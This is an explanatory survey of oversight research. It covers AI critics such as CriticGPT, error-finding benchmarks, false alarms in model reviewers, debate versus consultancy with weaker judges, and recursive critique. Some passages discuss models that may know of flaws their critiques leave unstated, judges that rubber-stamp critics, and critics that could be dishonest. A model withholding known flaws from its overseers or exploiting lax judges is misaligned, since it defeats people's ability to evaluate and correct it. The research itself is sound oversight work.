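If a method always picks the better of two answers, its choice beats a random pick from the same pair 75% of the time, counting ties as half a win. A method that picks at random scores 50%.

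When D is higher than C, the model's ratings separate good answers from bad ones better than its critiques do. The model may then have information about a flaw that its critique leaves out, so evaluators may miss the flaw and reward the answer in training.

On the summaries, D was higher than C by about the same amount for small and large models. On artificial tasks, C was higher for six-digit addition and a reading test, but D was higher for logic problems in which the model had to make every clause of a formula true and a critique named a false clause.

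The gap is only rough evidence of unstated knowledge. A model may rate a summary poorly for reasons other than flaws, for instance because the style matches that of a contractor who tends to write weak summaries. A person (or a program, on the artificial tasks) also checks each critique, which gives C an advantage and could explain why it sometimes scored higher.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained separate models to classify programs as sound or sabotaged. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A discriminator can therefore miss flaws that a critic can describe, so D is not an upper limit on what a model can detect.

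### A critic trained on inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews short Python programs written by ChatGPT. Each critique quotes lines of the program and comments on them. The team trained it with RLHF on people's ratings of critiques. As usual with RLHF, the raters may not know whether a critique is right.

To solve this, the researchers paid contractors to insert bugs. In one example, a function was supposed to return several separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to return several references to a single list, so that editing one would change them all. Contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler.

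The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program. For each critique, they marked whether it caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, complained about trivia or invented a problem. They also gave it an overall rating, which was used to train the reward model. The contractors agreed with each other much more when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

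The team tested the critic on newly inserted bugs and on natural mistakes by ChatGPT that a contractor had already noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find, but less like the errors that models usually make. For comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote critiques without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

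CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did, and raters who did not know who wrote each critique preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time. Its advantage was smaller on natural bugs.

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person alone | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
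| CriticGPT against ChatGPT as critic | 62.7% |

McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they didn't always know the relevant programming libraries. Better reviewers might well have beaten the critic.

In the combined condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, often deleting comments but seldom adding any. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques written by people alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own critiques but contained fewer invented bugs, so the contractors helped mainly by removing CriticGPT's mistakes.

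OpenAI wrote in its announcement of this work, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time." That figure is the preference rate in the second row of the table. It comes from comparisons between two critiques of the same faulty program and doesn't measure how often people judged programs correctly.

The team also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers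 only answers it had flagged. About three-quarters of the critic's reports did not reveal a serious problem.

### Trading found bugs against invented ones

A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to report one that doesn't exist. In one test, a program was supposed to open files only in a directory called "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the program checked only whether the path began with that name, so it would also accept a directory such as "/safedir2". But it also flagged the program for opening files only for reading, though nobody had asked for anything else.

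McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure. The search makes the critic start a comment by quoting a piece of the program and samples four ways of continuing. The reward model scores these, the search keeps the best two, and the process repeats until there are 28 candidate critiques. The search then picks the critique with the highest value of

reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

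Suppose a critique with two quoted passages has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five has a score of 0.6. With a length bonus of 0.1 per passage, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the search picks the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.6, so it picks the longer one. The experimenter can therefore get more cautious or more thorough critiques without retraining the critic.

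When CriticGPT worked alone, its claims were less accurate at settings where it covered more problems. People working with CriticGPT covered about as many problems as it did alone, with fewer invented or trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between accuracy and coverage is best for training. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of human ratings at each of several settings and train a model on each set, which they considered too expensive.

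### Why finding more flaws is different from judging better

In the debate experiments, judges chose between a right and a wrong answer, and researchers counted how often they chose correctly. The critique studies mostly measured how many flaws people found and which critiques they preferred, often on work already known to be faulty. These measures show whether critiques help people reject bad work, but judge accuracy also depends on whether people still accept good work.

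Suppose an evaluator reviews 100 programs, 20 of which have a serious bug. The invented figures below describe a critic that doubles the number of bugs the evaluator catches but also raises false alarms about sound programs.

| | Evaluator alone | Evaluator with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Sound programs rejected | 4 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 76% |
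| False positive rate | 60% | 20% |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The critic lowers the evaluator's accuracy by 8 points, though it would look very successful in a study that counted only the bugs found. The result depends on how common bugs are. If half of the programs were buggy, as in an experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same critic would raise accuracy from 67.5% to 77.5%. It raises accuracy only when more than one program in three is buggy.

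Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily make the critic a bad choice for training. The critic reduces the share of buggy programs among those the evaluator accepts from 14% (12 of 88) to 6% (4 of 64). Whether this is worth the lost rewards for good code depends on the training method and how much harm a bug can do.

Subtracting the false alarm rate from the catch rate gives a score that counts both effects. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses this score for reviewers of documents that may cite outdated clauses. It pairs each faulty answer with a matching correct one and counts a catch only if the reviewer gives the right reason. In the example above, the score rises from 35 to 55 points. The score does not depend on how common bugs are, so a critic can improve it while making the evaluator less accurate on a particular set of programs.

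Both OpenAI teams also tried to measure people's judgments more directly. Saunders and colleagues first asked evaluators to compare summaries, and used the combined opinion of five unassisted people as the reference. Critiques written by people made evaluators significantly more accurate, but the small improvement from model-written critiques could have been chance. The team gave up on this design because it needed so much labelling, so the null result is weak evidence against model critiques. The gain from human critiques does show that evaluators had room to improve.

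In another test, Saunders and colleagues used only the model's own ratings. The model had to tell an honest summary from a misleading one, either by rating each summary for flaws directly or by writing several critiques of it and using the rating of the most helpful critique. The critique-based ratings became more accurate with more critiques, but never as accurate as the direct ratings. The researchers took this as a negative sign for a very simple form of debate, in which an answer counts as good if nobody produces a helpful critique of it.

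McAleese and colleagues ran an experiment closer to debate. They took difficult programming-contest problems and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them. The team suspects this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce solutions that were hard to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at finding what was wrong. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure.

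Neither team ran a debate with people on the same material, so these tests do not show that critiques are worse than debate. McAleese and colleagues thought a single critique might be much weaker than a debate or a consultancy, in which a model can explain a problem over several turns.

### How well newer models find errors

Later tests measure whether models can identify errors that experts have marked. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts had checked the solutions and, for most of the flawed ones, described or located the error. The team tested eight models on two tasks, deciding whether a solution was correct and naming the error if it was flawed. Another model judged whether the named error matched the expert's.

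| Flawed material | Best model names the error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam solutions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Solutions to very hard science questions | 69% | 79% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Solutions to problems that require theorems | 87% | 91% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Arguments about whether a Python program works | 77% | 60% (human experts) |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 40% | 26% (human experts) |

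The best models outperformed individual experts on some of these tasks, although the medical comparison used only one clinician, on questions chosen to be difficult. On the science and theorem tasks, OpenAI's o3 did better when given the correct solution, so models were missing errors they could recognise with more information. The newest of the eight models dates from May 2025, so these scores probably understate what the best critics can do now.

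Errors were hardest to find in arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, where both models and people tended to miss subtle mistakes. This is a problem for a judge who relies on a critic to check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Detecting a flaw and naming it were also separate skills. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at deciding whether a science solution was correct, but worse at naming the error. This resembles the gap between D and C in the summary study. GPT-4o may have had information it failed to express, or it may have rejected flawed solutions for the wrong reasons.

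The best F1 score for judging whether the science solutions were correct was 0.80, with correct solutions as the positive class. This should be compared with 0.67, the score a model would have got by accepting every solution, since half of them were correct.

### False alarms in newer critics

Models differ greatly in how readily they report a problem. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) compared how model reviewers and human annotators screened tasks for a programming benchmark.

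| Reviewer | Problem tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 62% | 31 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 42% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 15% | 22 points |
| Senior human annotator | 99% | 31% | 68 points |
| Lead human annotator | 96% | 31% | 66 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 caught nearly as many of the problems as the human annotators did, but it flagged twice as many sound tasks. GPT-5 flagged few sound tasks but missed most of the problems. The published rates are consistent with a sample containing only 26 sound tasks, so the false alarm rates are imprecise, though the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and the human annotators is large.

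The same trade-off appears in legal work. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice when a citation does not support the claim it accompanies. The models caught nearly all the easy errors. On the hard errors, where the citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong passage, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. Better prompts raised the catch rate but also produced more false alarms, and no model did well on both measures for the hard errors.

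A critic can also invent many defects while missing many real ones. *PatRe* (2026) tested models on finding legal defects in patent applications. On the rule about which kinds of invention can be patented, their fabrication rate was 72.8%, and they missed 48.8% of the real defects. Making such a critic stricter or more lenient would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

Only some models are too critical. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60% to 65% of their mistakes by accepting a wrong answer. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), one model flagged 47% of correct database queries as defective, while two others flagged none. With only 15 queries, the differences between the models were not statistically significant.

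Tests with artificial bugs can make critics look much better than they are in practice. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) evaluated five models on 150 code reviews and reported an F1 score of 0.847 on artificial bugs but only 0.066 on real pull requests (changes that programmers propose to a shared codebase). The models missed almost all performance problems, such as inefficient database queries. CriticGPT also had a smaller advantage on natural bugs than on artificial ones, although the natural bugs were easier for people to find.

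Finding a flaw may not lead to a working program either. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), models wrote fixes for real software issues, and a model from a different company reviewed the fixes so that they could be revised. Of 40 completed attempts, four passed hidden tests before the review, and the same four passed afterwards. The attempts covered only 12 issues, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit from review.

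False alarms are hardest to measure in everyday use, because nobody knows which of the rejected work was sound. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) therefore gives no false alarm rate for its set of model critics. It reports that errors got past them in 7.9% of 522 sessions, though this counts only errors that users noticed.

OpenAI now uses automated code review on a large scale. Maja Trębacz, who devised CriticGPT's search procedure, describes the newer system with colleagues in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of that work, the reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, and OpenAI tuned it to avoid false alarms even if it misses some bugs. It reviews more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI,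 programmers change their code after 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that they take the comments seriously, but they may sometimes change sound code because of a mistaken comment. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz named over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

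## Code and logic puzzles: when a critic helps a model judge

Two studies from 2026 measured verdicts directly, which most of OpenAI's tests of critiques did not. Both used model judges and solutions that software could check. In February, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges usually did worse after a debate than after a consultancy. In May, however, Elasky and colleagues found that debate made judges considerably better in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

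In both studies, the models defended solutions they had written themselves. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an earlier project that showed how hard it is to have models defend assigned wrong answers about code. Five people who could not program judged which of two outputs a short function would produce. GPT-4-Turbo argued in one pilot and Claude 3 Opus in another, which used harder functions. Judges were right after 8 of 10 debates in each pilot, and after all 10 consultancies with GPT-4-Turbo and 9 of 10 with Claude 3 Opus. The dishonest consultants were too easy to catch. One had to claim that a function that counts sentences starting with "I" finds one in "Hello world", and resorted to talking about the function's "abstract" logic. On the harder functions, the honest models also made many mistakes, and the team dropped the project. When models propose their own solutions,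 the wrong ones are real mistakes, and nobody has to persuade a model to lie.

### Two proposers who are both wrong

Elasky and Nakasako used GPT-5-nano to judge GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B to judge Qwen3-8B. (Qwen is Alibaba's model family, and "8B" means 8 billion parameters.) The models worked on BigCodeBench+, a corrected set of Python tasks, and on ARC-AGI, puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another.

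In half of the comparisons, two proposers each wrote a solution and argued for two rounds, and the judge could accept both solutions or reject both. The other half had one proposer and a critic. In the matching consultancies, the models defended their solutions without responding to each other. In another condition, the judge saw the solutions but no arguments.

Judges were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Debate did better only on ARC-AGI when debaters chose the best of four versions of each speech. Arguments didn't help under either protocol, since in nearly every condition judges who saw only the solutions were at least as accurate as those who also read the arguments.

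The worst results came from the GPT-5 models on code with two proposers. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after a consultancy and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, 62% of its verdicts were correct after a consultancy and 11% after a debate. Two-proposer debates changed 21% of the verdicts that judges gave when they saw the solutions without arguments, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Consultancies changed 4.6% of verdicts.

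Elasky and Nakasako mention preliminary signs that judges are biased towards ruling both solutions correct. This fits the 90% false positive rate better than their suggestion that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. A judge who thought exactly one solution was right would accept one of two wrong solutions and reject the other, giving a false positive rate of 50% when each solution is counted separately.

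This failure can be hard to see in overall accuracy. Both GPT-5-mini proposers were right in 82% of the code rounds, so both were wrong in at most 18%. A 51-point drop on those rounds therefore lowers overall accuracy by at most 9 points. But oversight matters most in these rounds, because neither model has offered a right answer.

### One proposer and a critic

The team then stopped using two proposers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge scores each only on its own final answer. In the May study, one copy of the strong model writes a solution, and a second copy reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then argue for two rounds, and the weaker judge rules on the solution. In the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, the second debater always had to oppose the first. The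 baseline in the May study is open consultancy.

The code problems were 976 programming-contest tasks from CodeContests+, which has more thorough tests than the older collection it builds on. The logic problems were the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. A solution to an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle counts only if the whole grid is right.

| Task | Strong model / judge | Share each solves alone | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | Wrong solutions accepted, consultancy → debate |
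|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 61% → 33% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 49% → 22% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 70% → 47% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 42% → 42% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 38% → 43% |

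The last column is calculated from the published error counts. Elasky and colleagues report false positives as a share of all verdicts, so they describe the improvement in the first three pairings as 7 to 10 points. As a share of the wrong solutions, the improvement is 23 to 28 points. The judges rejected about as many correct solutions after debate as after consultancy. In the last two pairings, the experiment was only large enough to detect gains of about 3 to 5 points or more, so a smaller benefit is possible.

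When Opus 4.5 saw only the solutions, it rejected about a third of the correct ones. After also reading the critic's opening statement, it accepted far more of the correct solutions, but also somewhat more of the wrong ones.

The critic helped the judge by more than adding text. On code, using a second consultant instead of the critic did not give the same benefit. That control left out the logic puzzles, but the token estimates suggest the same for them. In all three successful pairings, a debate cut down to the critic's opening statement used fewer tokens than a full consultancy and still gave better verdicts.

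### A better critic and a judge who checks

Models are often better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that alone does not ensure that a critic helps. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at classifying solutions than at solving the problems, yet debate helped in only three. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic must also classify solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

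The team had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program on an input or building a counterexample. The critic's scores in the next table are calculated from the published counts of its right and wrong assessments.

| Strong model / judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, solution only | Judge's macro-F1, after debate | Verdicts with checking, consultancy → debate |
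|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 67% → 53% |

In one transcript from the larger Qwen pairing, a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s, or to report that none exists. The proposer's program rejected s as too small only if s was below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge derived it again and tried n = 3 and s = 3, an input neither debater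 had used. The smallest possible sum for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the judge rejected the program because it should have reported that no tree exists.

In one gpt-oss transcript, the judge dismissed a correct objection. The proposer's program printed 4 for n = 0, where the right answer is 1, and the critic pointed out that the program failed on that input. The judge drew up a table of test cases that wrongly showed the program printing 1 for n = 0, citing a special case that the code didn't contain. It then accepted the program with 99% confidence. Tracing three lines of code would have confirmed the critic's objection.

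These two transcripts make it plausible that checking matters, but the five pairings can't show how much, because the judges that seldom checked were also the ones whose critics had no advantage over them. The gpt-oss judge working alone was about 6 points better than its critic, so simply following the critic would have made it worse. The checking rates are also rough, since each comes from 51 to 89 verdicts and no person has verified the reviewing model's labels.

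A later analysis by the same team casts doubt on how much even the successful judges checked. In the first three pairings, the judge's score after a debate is within about three points of the critic's. A judge who tested each objection properly should catch some of the critic's mistakes and be more accurate than the critic, but only Opus 4.5 did noticeably better. Elasky and colleagues found that the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view despite instructions to verify it, which a judge can do even when it writes out a calculation.

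If so, a developer who trusts the critic could use its vote and drop the judge. Based on the scores in the table, this would probably work about as well. A separate judge is worth having when the critic may be dishonest, but these experiments did not include dishonest critics.

### Prompts and stronger judges

Part of debate's 14-point gain over consultancy in the larger Qwen pairing came from the judge's instructions, which told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through a test of its own before ruling. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and two related passages, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 after consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 after debate. This reduced the gain to 7.3 points, which they consider the more reliable estimate.

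The sceptical instructions apparently encouraged the judge to invent bugs. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge overruled them because it thought an index of −1 would overwrite the last item in a list, but the line above prevented that. Telling a weak judge to check can therefore backfire if the judge makes mistakes while checking.

The team did not repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains of 14 to 16 points may be inflated too. With gpt-oss, the simpler prompt lowered scores under every protocol, partly because the judge gave more verdicts in an unreadable format. Debate still made no significant difference.

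The team also replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with the 122B model itself, leaving the solutions and arguments unchanged.

| Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge: Qwen3.5-35B | Judge: Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Simpler prompt | 7.3 points | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Macro-F1 after debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 in all four cases. Debate's gain over consultancy shrank because the stronger judge did better after consultancy. This is the best evidence that the gap between critic and judge matters, because only the judge changed, whereas the comparison between pairings also involves different model families and tasks.

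### Mathematics

The team was at first reluctant to use mathematics problems because models often reached correct final answers through illogical steps, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported in the original version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*. Exposing such a step therefore did not show that the answer was wrong. The team suspected that the models had memorised the answers, so it collected olympiad problems published in the previous few months, but the models also reached correct answers to those through illogical steps.

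The June version includes such problems after all, with more than 700 for each of three pairings. The scores are macro-F1.

| Strong model / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairings as successes, bringing the total to five of eight. But all three judges did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone, apparently because a one-sided defence persuaded them to agree. Debate improved on the solution alone only for the larger Qwen pairing. The gpt-oss judge did equally well without any arguments, and Qwen3-4B did better without them. For a developer who can show the judge the solution, debate therefore helps in only one of the three mathematics pairings.

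### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of metric doesn't explain the May gains. The February study reported accuracy, while the May study reported macro-F1. Macro-F1 can favour a protocol just because it makes the judge accept fewer answers. After a reader raised this, Elasky and colleagues calculated what judges would score if they accepted solutions at random, but as often as the real judges did. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, they would score 0.498 under debate and 0.487 under consultancy, so acceptance rates account for only about one point of the 14-point gap. Accuracy also rose in all three successful May pairings, by 7.6 points on code and about 11 on each of the logic pairings.

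Dropping the second proposer probably helped. With a single solution, the judge can no longer assume that one of two wrong answers must be right, and an opponent who attacks a wrong solution is correct to do so. But this can't be the whole explanation. In February, debate did significantly worse in six of the eight comparisons with two proposers, but also in five of the eight with one proposer and a critic, a format close to the one that succeeded in May.

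Model strength fits the results better. The February judges were small. One of them, Qwen3-4B, also judged in May, with a much stronger critic, and debate didn't help it then either. All the successes involved larger or more advanced judges. But strength is not sufficient, as the gpt-oss pairing shows. Carro and colleagues also found that the effects of debate ranged from significant gains to losses in more than 40 experiments with model judges.

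Faulty tests may have distorted the February results as well. The scoring counted a solution as a false positive if the judge accepted it and the benchmark's tests rejected it, even if the tests were wrong. One BigCodeBench task asks for a series of dates that includes both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted both, so both counted as false positives.

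Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 original tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. Their repairs raised the judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 points. A more thorough review for the May study flagged 646 tasks, so the first review missed at least 267 of them.

In February, Elasky and colleagues reported a 90% false positive rate for debate on the corrected benchmark and blamed credulous judges. In May, they said the figure came from the uncorrected version and blamed its faulty tests. The new explanation is incomplete, because the same tests applied to consultancy, where the rate was 39%. Faulty tests could produce that gap only if debate made judges more willing to accept reasonable programs that the tests wrongly rejected. Some of the apparent errors would then have been good verdicts. Rerunning the two-proposer debates on the fully corrected tasks would show whether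 the tests caused the gap, but the May experiments used other benchmarks.

The February code tasks were also too easy for GPT-5-mini, so there were few wrong solutions for a critic to expose. This doesn't explain the results on ARC-AGI, where both GPT-5-mini proposers were right in only 44% of rounds and debate still usually failed to help. The team changed the models, tasks, prompts and format between the two studies, so the results don't show how much each change mattered. The stronger judges and critics are the most likely main cause of the difference, because changing only the judge in the May study had a large effect.

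### A critic with no reason to attack

Five pairings are weak evidence for a general rule about when debate helps. Both logic pairings used frontier models and both failures were on code, so it is hard to separate the effect of a better critic from the effects of general ability or the type of task.

In every pairing, the critic and judge came from the same model family. Arguments from a related model may be easier for a judge to follow, but the two models may also overlook the same mistakes. Elasky and colleagues think the second effect is more likely. Pairing models from different families would test this.

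The critic's incentives are a more serious limitation. Its instructions describe a collaborative review in which it wins by assessing the solution correctly and loses if it attacks a solution the judge accepts. A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this is a more elaborate form of grading, not a debate, and that oversight research needs to test opponents that try to win. The team replied that it plans to train models in both collaborative and adversarial settings.

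When a critic is free to agree, it and the proposer can both be wrong, which is another form of the February problem. The published counts imply that critics endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions they reviewed, and the Opus critic endorsed about half. In those cases the judge hears no objection, and it seldom rejects the solution on its own. An opponent rewarded for attacking would miss fewer flaws, but it would also attack correct solutions, and a judge that tends to follow the critic would wrongly reject some of them.

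Cooperation has produced good results elsewhere, under favourable conditions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two models with different answers look for exactly where they disagree, and change their answers if persuaded. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time after these exchanges and 49.2% after debates with fixed positions. Jiang and colleagues expect the judge to accept almost any answer the models agree on, and assume that the models are honest. They also used only questions on which one of the two models started with the right answer.

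## Critiques of critiques and further rounds of debate

When a judge follows the critic, as the judges of code and logic puzzles probably did, its verdict is only as good as the critique. One remedy is another round of debate, in which whoever wrote the answer replies to the critique. Another is to have someone else assess the critique. Khan and colleagues noted in introducing their debate experiments that a critique of the critique can help when it is hard to tell whether the first one is right. Recursive critique is a protocol based on this idea, and Wen and colleagues tested it on people and on language models.

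### The hypothesis and the cost of each level

If Wen and colleagues are right that a critique is easier to judge than to write at every level of a chain of critiques, then a person who cannot assess a model's answer directly could still supervise the model by judging critiques higher in the chain.

In an example from the instructions to annotators, a reading question asks which of four options does not illustrate the value of traditional crafts. One answer picks an option about farm tools. The other picks an option about medical pottery, because the passage mentions pottery only for household use. A C1 critic has to weigh both arguments against the passage. The C2 judge receives two critiques that both point to the word "medical", and only has to compare one option with one sentence. In this case, though, the critics already agree and the extra level does not change the answer.

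Wen and colleagues compare each level with majority votes that take the same amount of writing. A C1 verdict takes three pieces of writing (two answers and one critique), a C2 verdict five and a C3 verdict seven. They therefore compare a C3 verdict with a vote among seven separate answers, a vote among five critiques of the same two answers, and a vote among three C2 assessments. They also use a *naive vote*, which counts the answers given so far in the chain. A judge who does no better than the naive vote is only siding with the majority.

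This count doesn't include reading. A C3 judge has to read six earlier pieces, while each of seven voters reads only the question.

### People judging people

In the first experiment, 32 annotators filled every role, and each task had 64 questions. On school mathematics, 66.3% of the first answers were right. Accuracy rose to 82.5% at C1, 90.6% at C2 and 93.8% at C3.

With 64 questions, each question is worth 1.6 percentage points, and an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The difference between C2 and C3 is two questions and could easily be chance. The 16-point difference between answers and critiques is much harder to explain by chance.

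However, a rise in accuracy doesn't show that judging gets easier at higher levels. Suppose a judge accepts whatever two inputs agree on and, when exactly one of them is right, picks it 80% of the time. If the inputs' errors are independent, a chain of such judges raises accuracy from 66% to 80%, then 89%, then 95%. This is close to what Wen and colleagues observed, but the hypothetical judges are equally skilled at every level, and accuracy rises only because each level starts from better inputs. A direct test of the hypothesis would compare how often judges at each level choose correctly between one right and one wrong input, a figure Wen and colleagues report for their model judges.

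### People judging a model

In the next experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 or 72 billion parameters wrote the answers and the lower levels of critique, and a person gave only the top-level verdict. The researchers took questions from school mathematics and a Chinese test for university students of English, leaving out those the model always got right or always got wrong.

These are the results on the English test. People who answered the questions themselves were right 34.4% of the time.

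| Who judged what | With Qwen2.5-7B | With Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 52.3% | 65.6% |
| C1 by a person | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| C1 by the model | 61.7% | 65.6% |
| C2 by a person | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| C2 by the model | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| C3 by a person | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Wen and colleagues compare the accuracy of human verdicts at each level with the model's accuracy one level below, because people were judging the model's output from that level. By this measure, people added 7 points at C1 with the smaller model and 1.6 with the larger one. They also improved on the smaller model in mathematics, where 46.1% of its answers were right, compared with 53.1% of human C1 verdicts. This is encouraging for oversight, since people who could answer only a third of the English questions still improved on the model's answers.

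The evidence for going to higher levels is weaker. Human accuracy was lower at C3 than at C2 in three of the four combinations of model and task, falling from 70.3% to 65.6% in mathematics with the larger model. On the English test, two of the six human verdicts were less accurate than the material they judged. Most of these differences are smaller than the standard error, which is about 6 points at this level of accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether it is better for a person to judge at C2 or C3.

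A more demanding comparison gives the model the same job as the person. On the English test, people beat the model at the same level in only two of four cases, by at most 2.4 points. They did better in mathematics, scoring 53.1% against 47.7% at C1 with the smaller model, and 70.3% against 64.1% at C2 with the larger one.

The extra reading doesn't seem to have slowed annotators down much. On the English test with the larger model, average completion time fell from 22.4 minutes for answering to 15.5 minutes for a C2 verdict. Annotators also became more confident, but their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. With the larger model, their average confidence rating was almost the same at C1 and C2, although accuracy fell by 3 points.

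### Models judging their own critiques

Wen and colleagues also had models run the whole chain on five sets of questions. Overall, neither critiques nor higher levels did much better than the first answers. The researchers' breakdown of verdicts by what the judge had received from the level below explains most of this result.

| Inputs | Gemma 2 9B at C1, C2, C3 | Qwen2.5-14B at C1, C2, C3 |
|---|---|---|
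| Both right | 64%, 90%, 93% | 98%, 97%, 99% |
| One right, one wrong | 42%, 47%, 51% | 56%, 56%, 52% |
| Both wrong | 14%, 5%, 3% | 1%, 2%, 1% |

The middle row directly tests the hypothesis. Qwen was no better at choosing between a right and a wrong input at C3 than at C1, and never did much better than chance. Gemma improved, but only from below 50% to about 50%.

Let B, S and N be the shares of cases in which both inputs are right, the inputs are split, and neither is right. Let b, s and n be the judge's accuracy in those cases. The average accuracy of the inputs is B + S/2, so the judge improves on them by

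gain = S(s − ½) + Nn − B(1 − b)

A judge who accepts every agreement and chooses at random when there is a split gains no accuracy. Qwen came close to this, with 56% accuracy on splits. Even if half of all cases were splits, that would add only about 3 percentage points.

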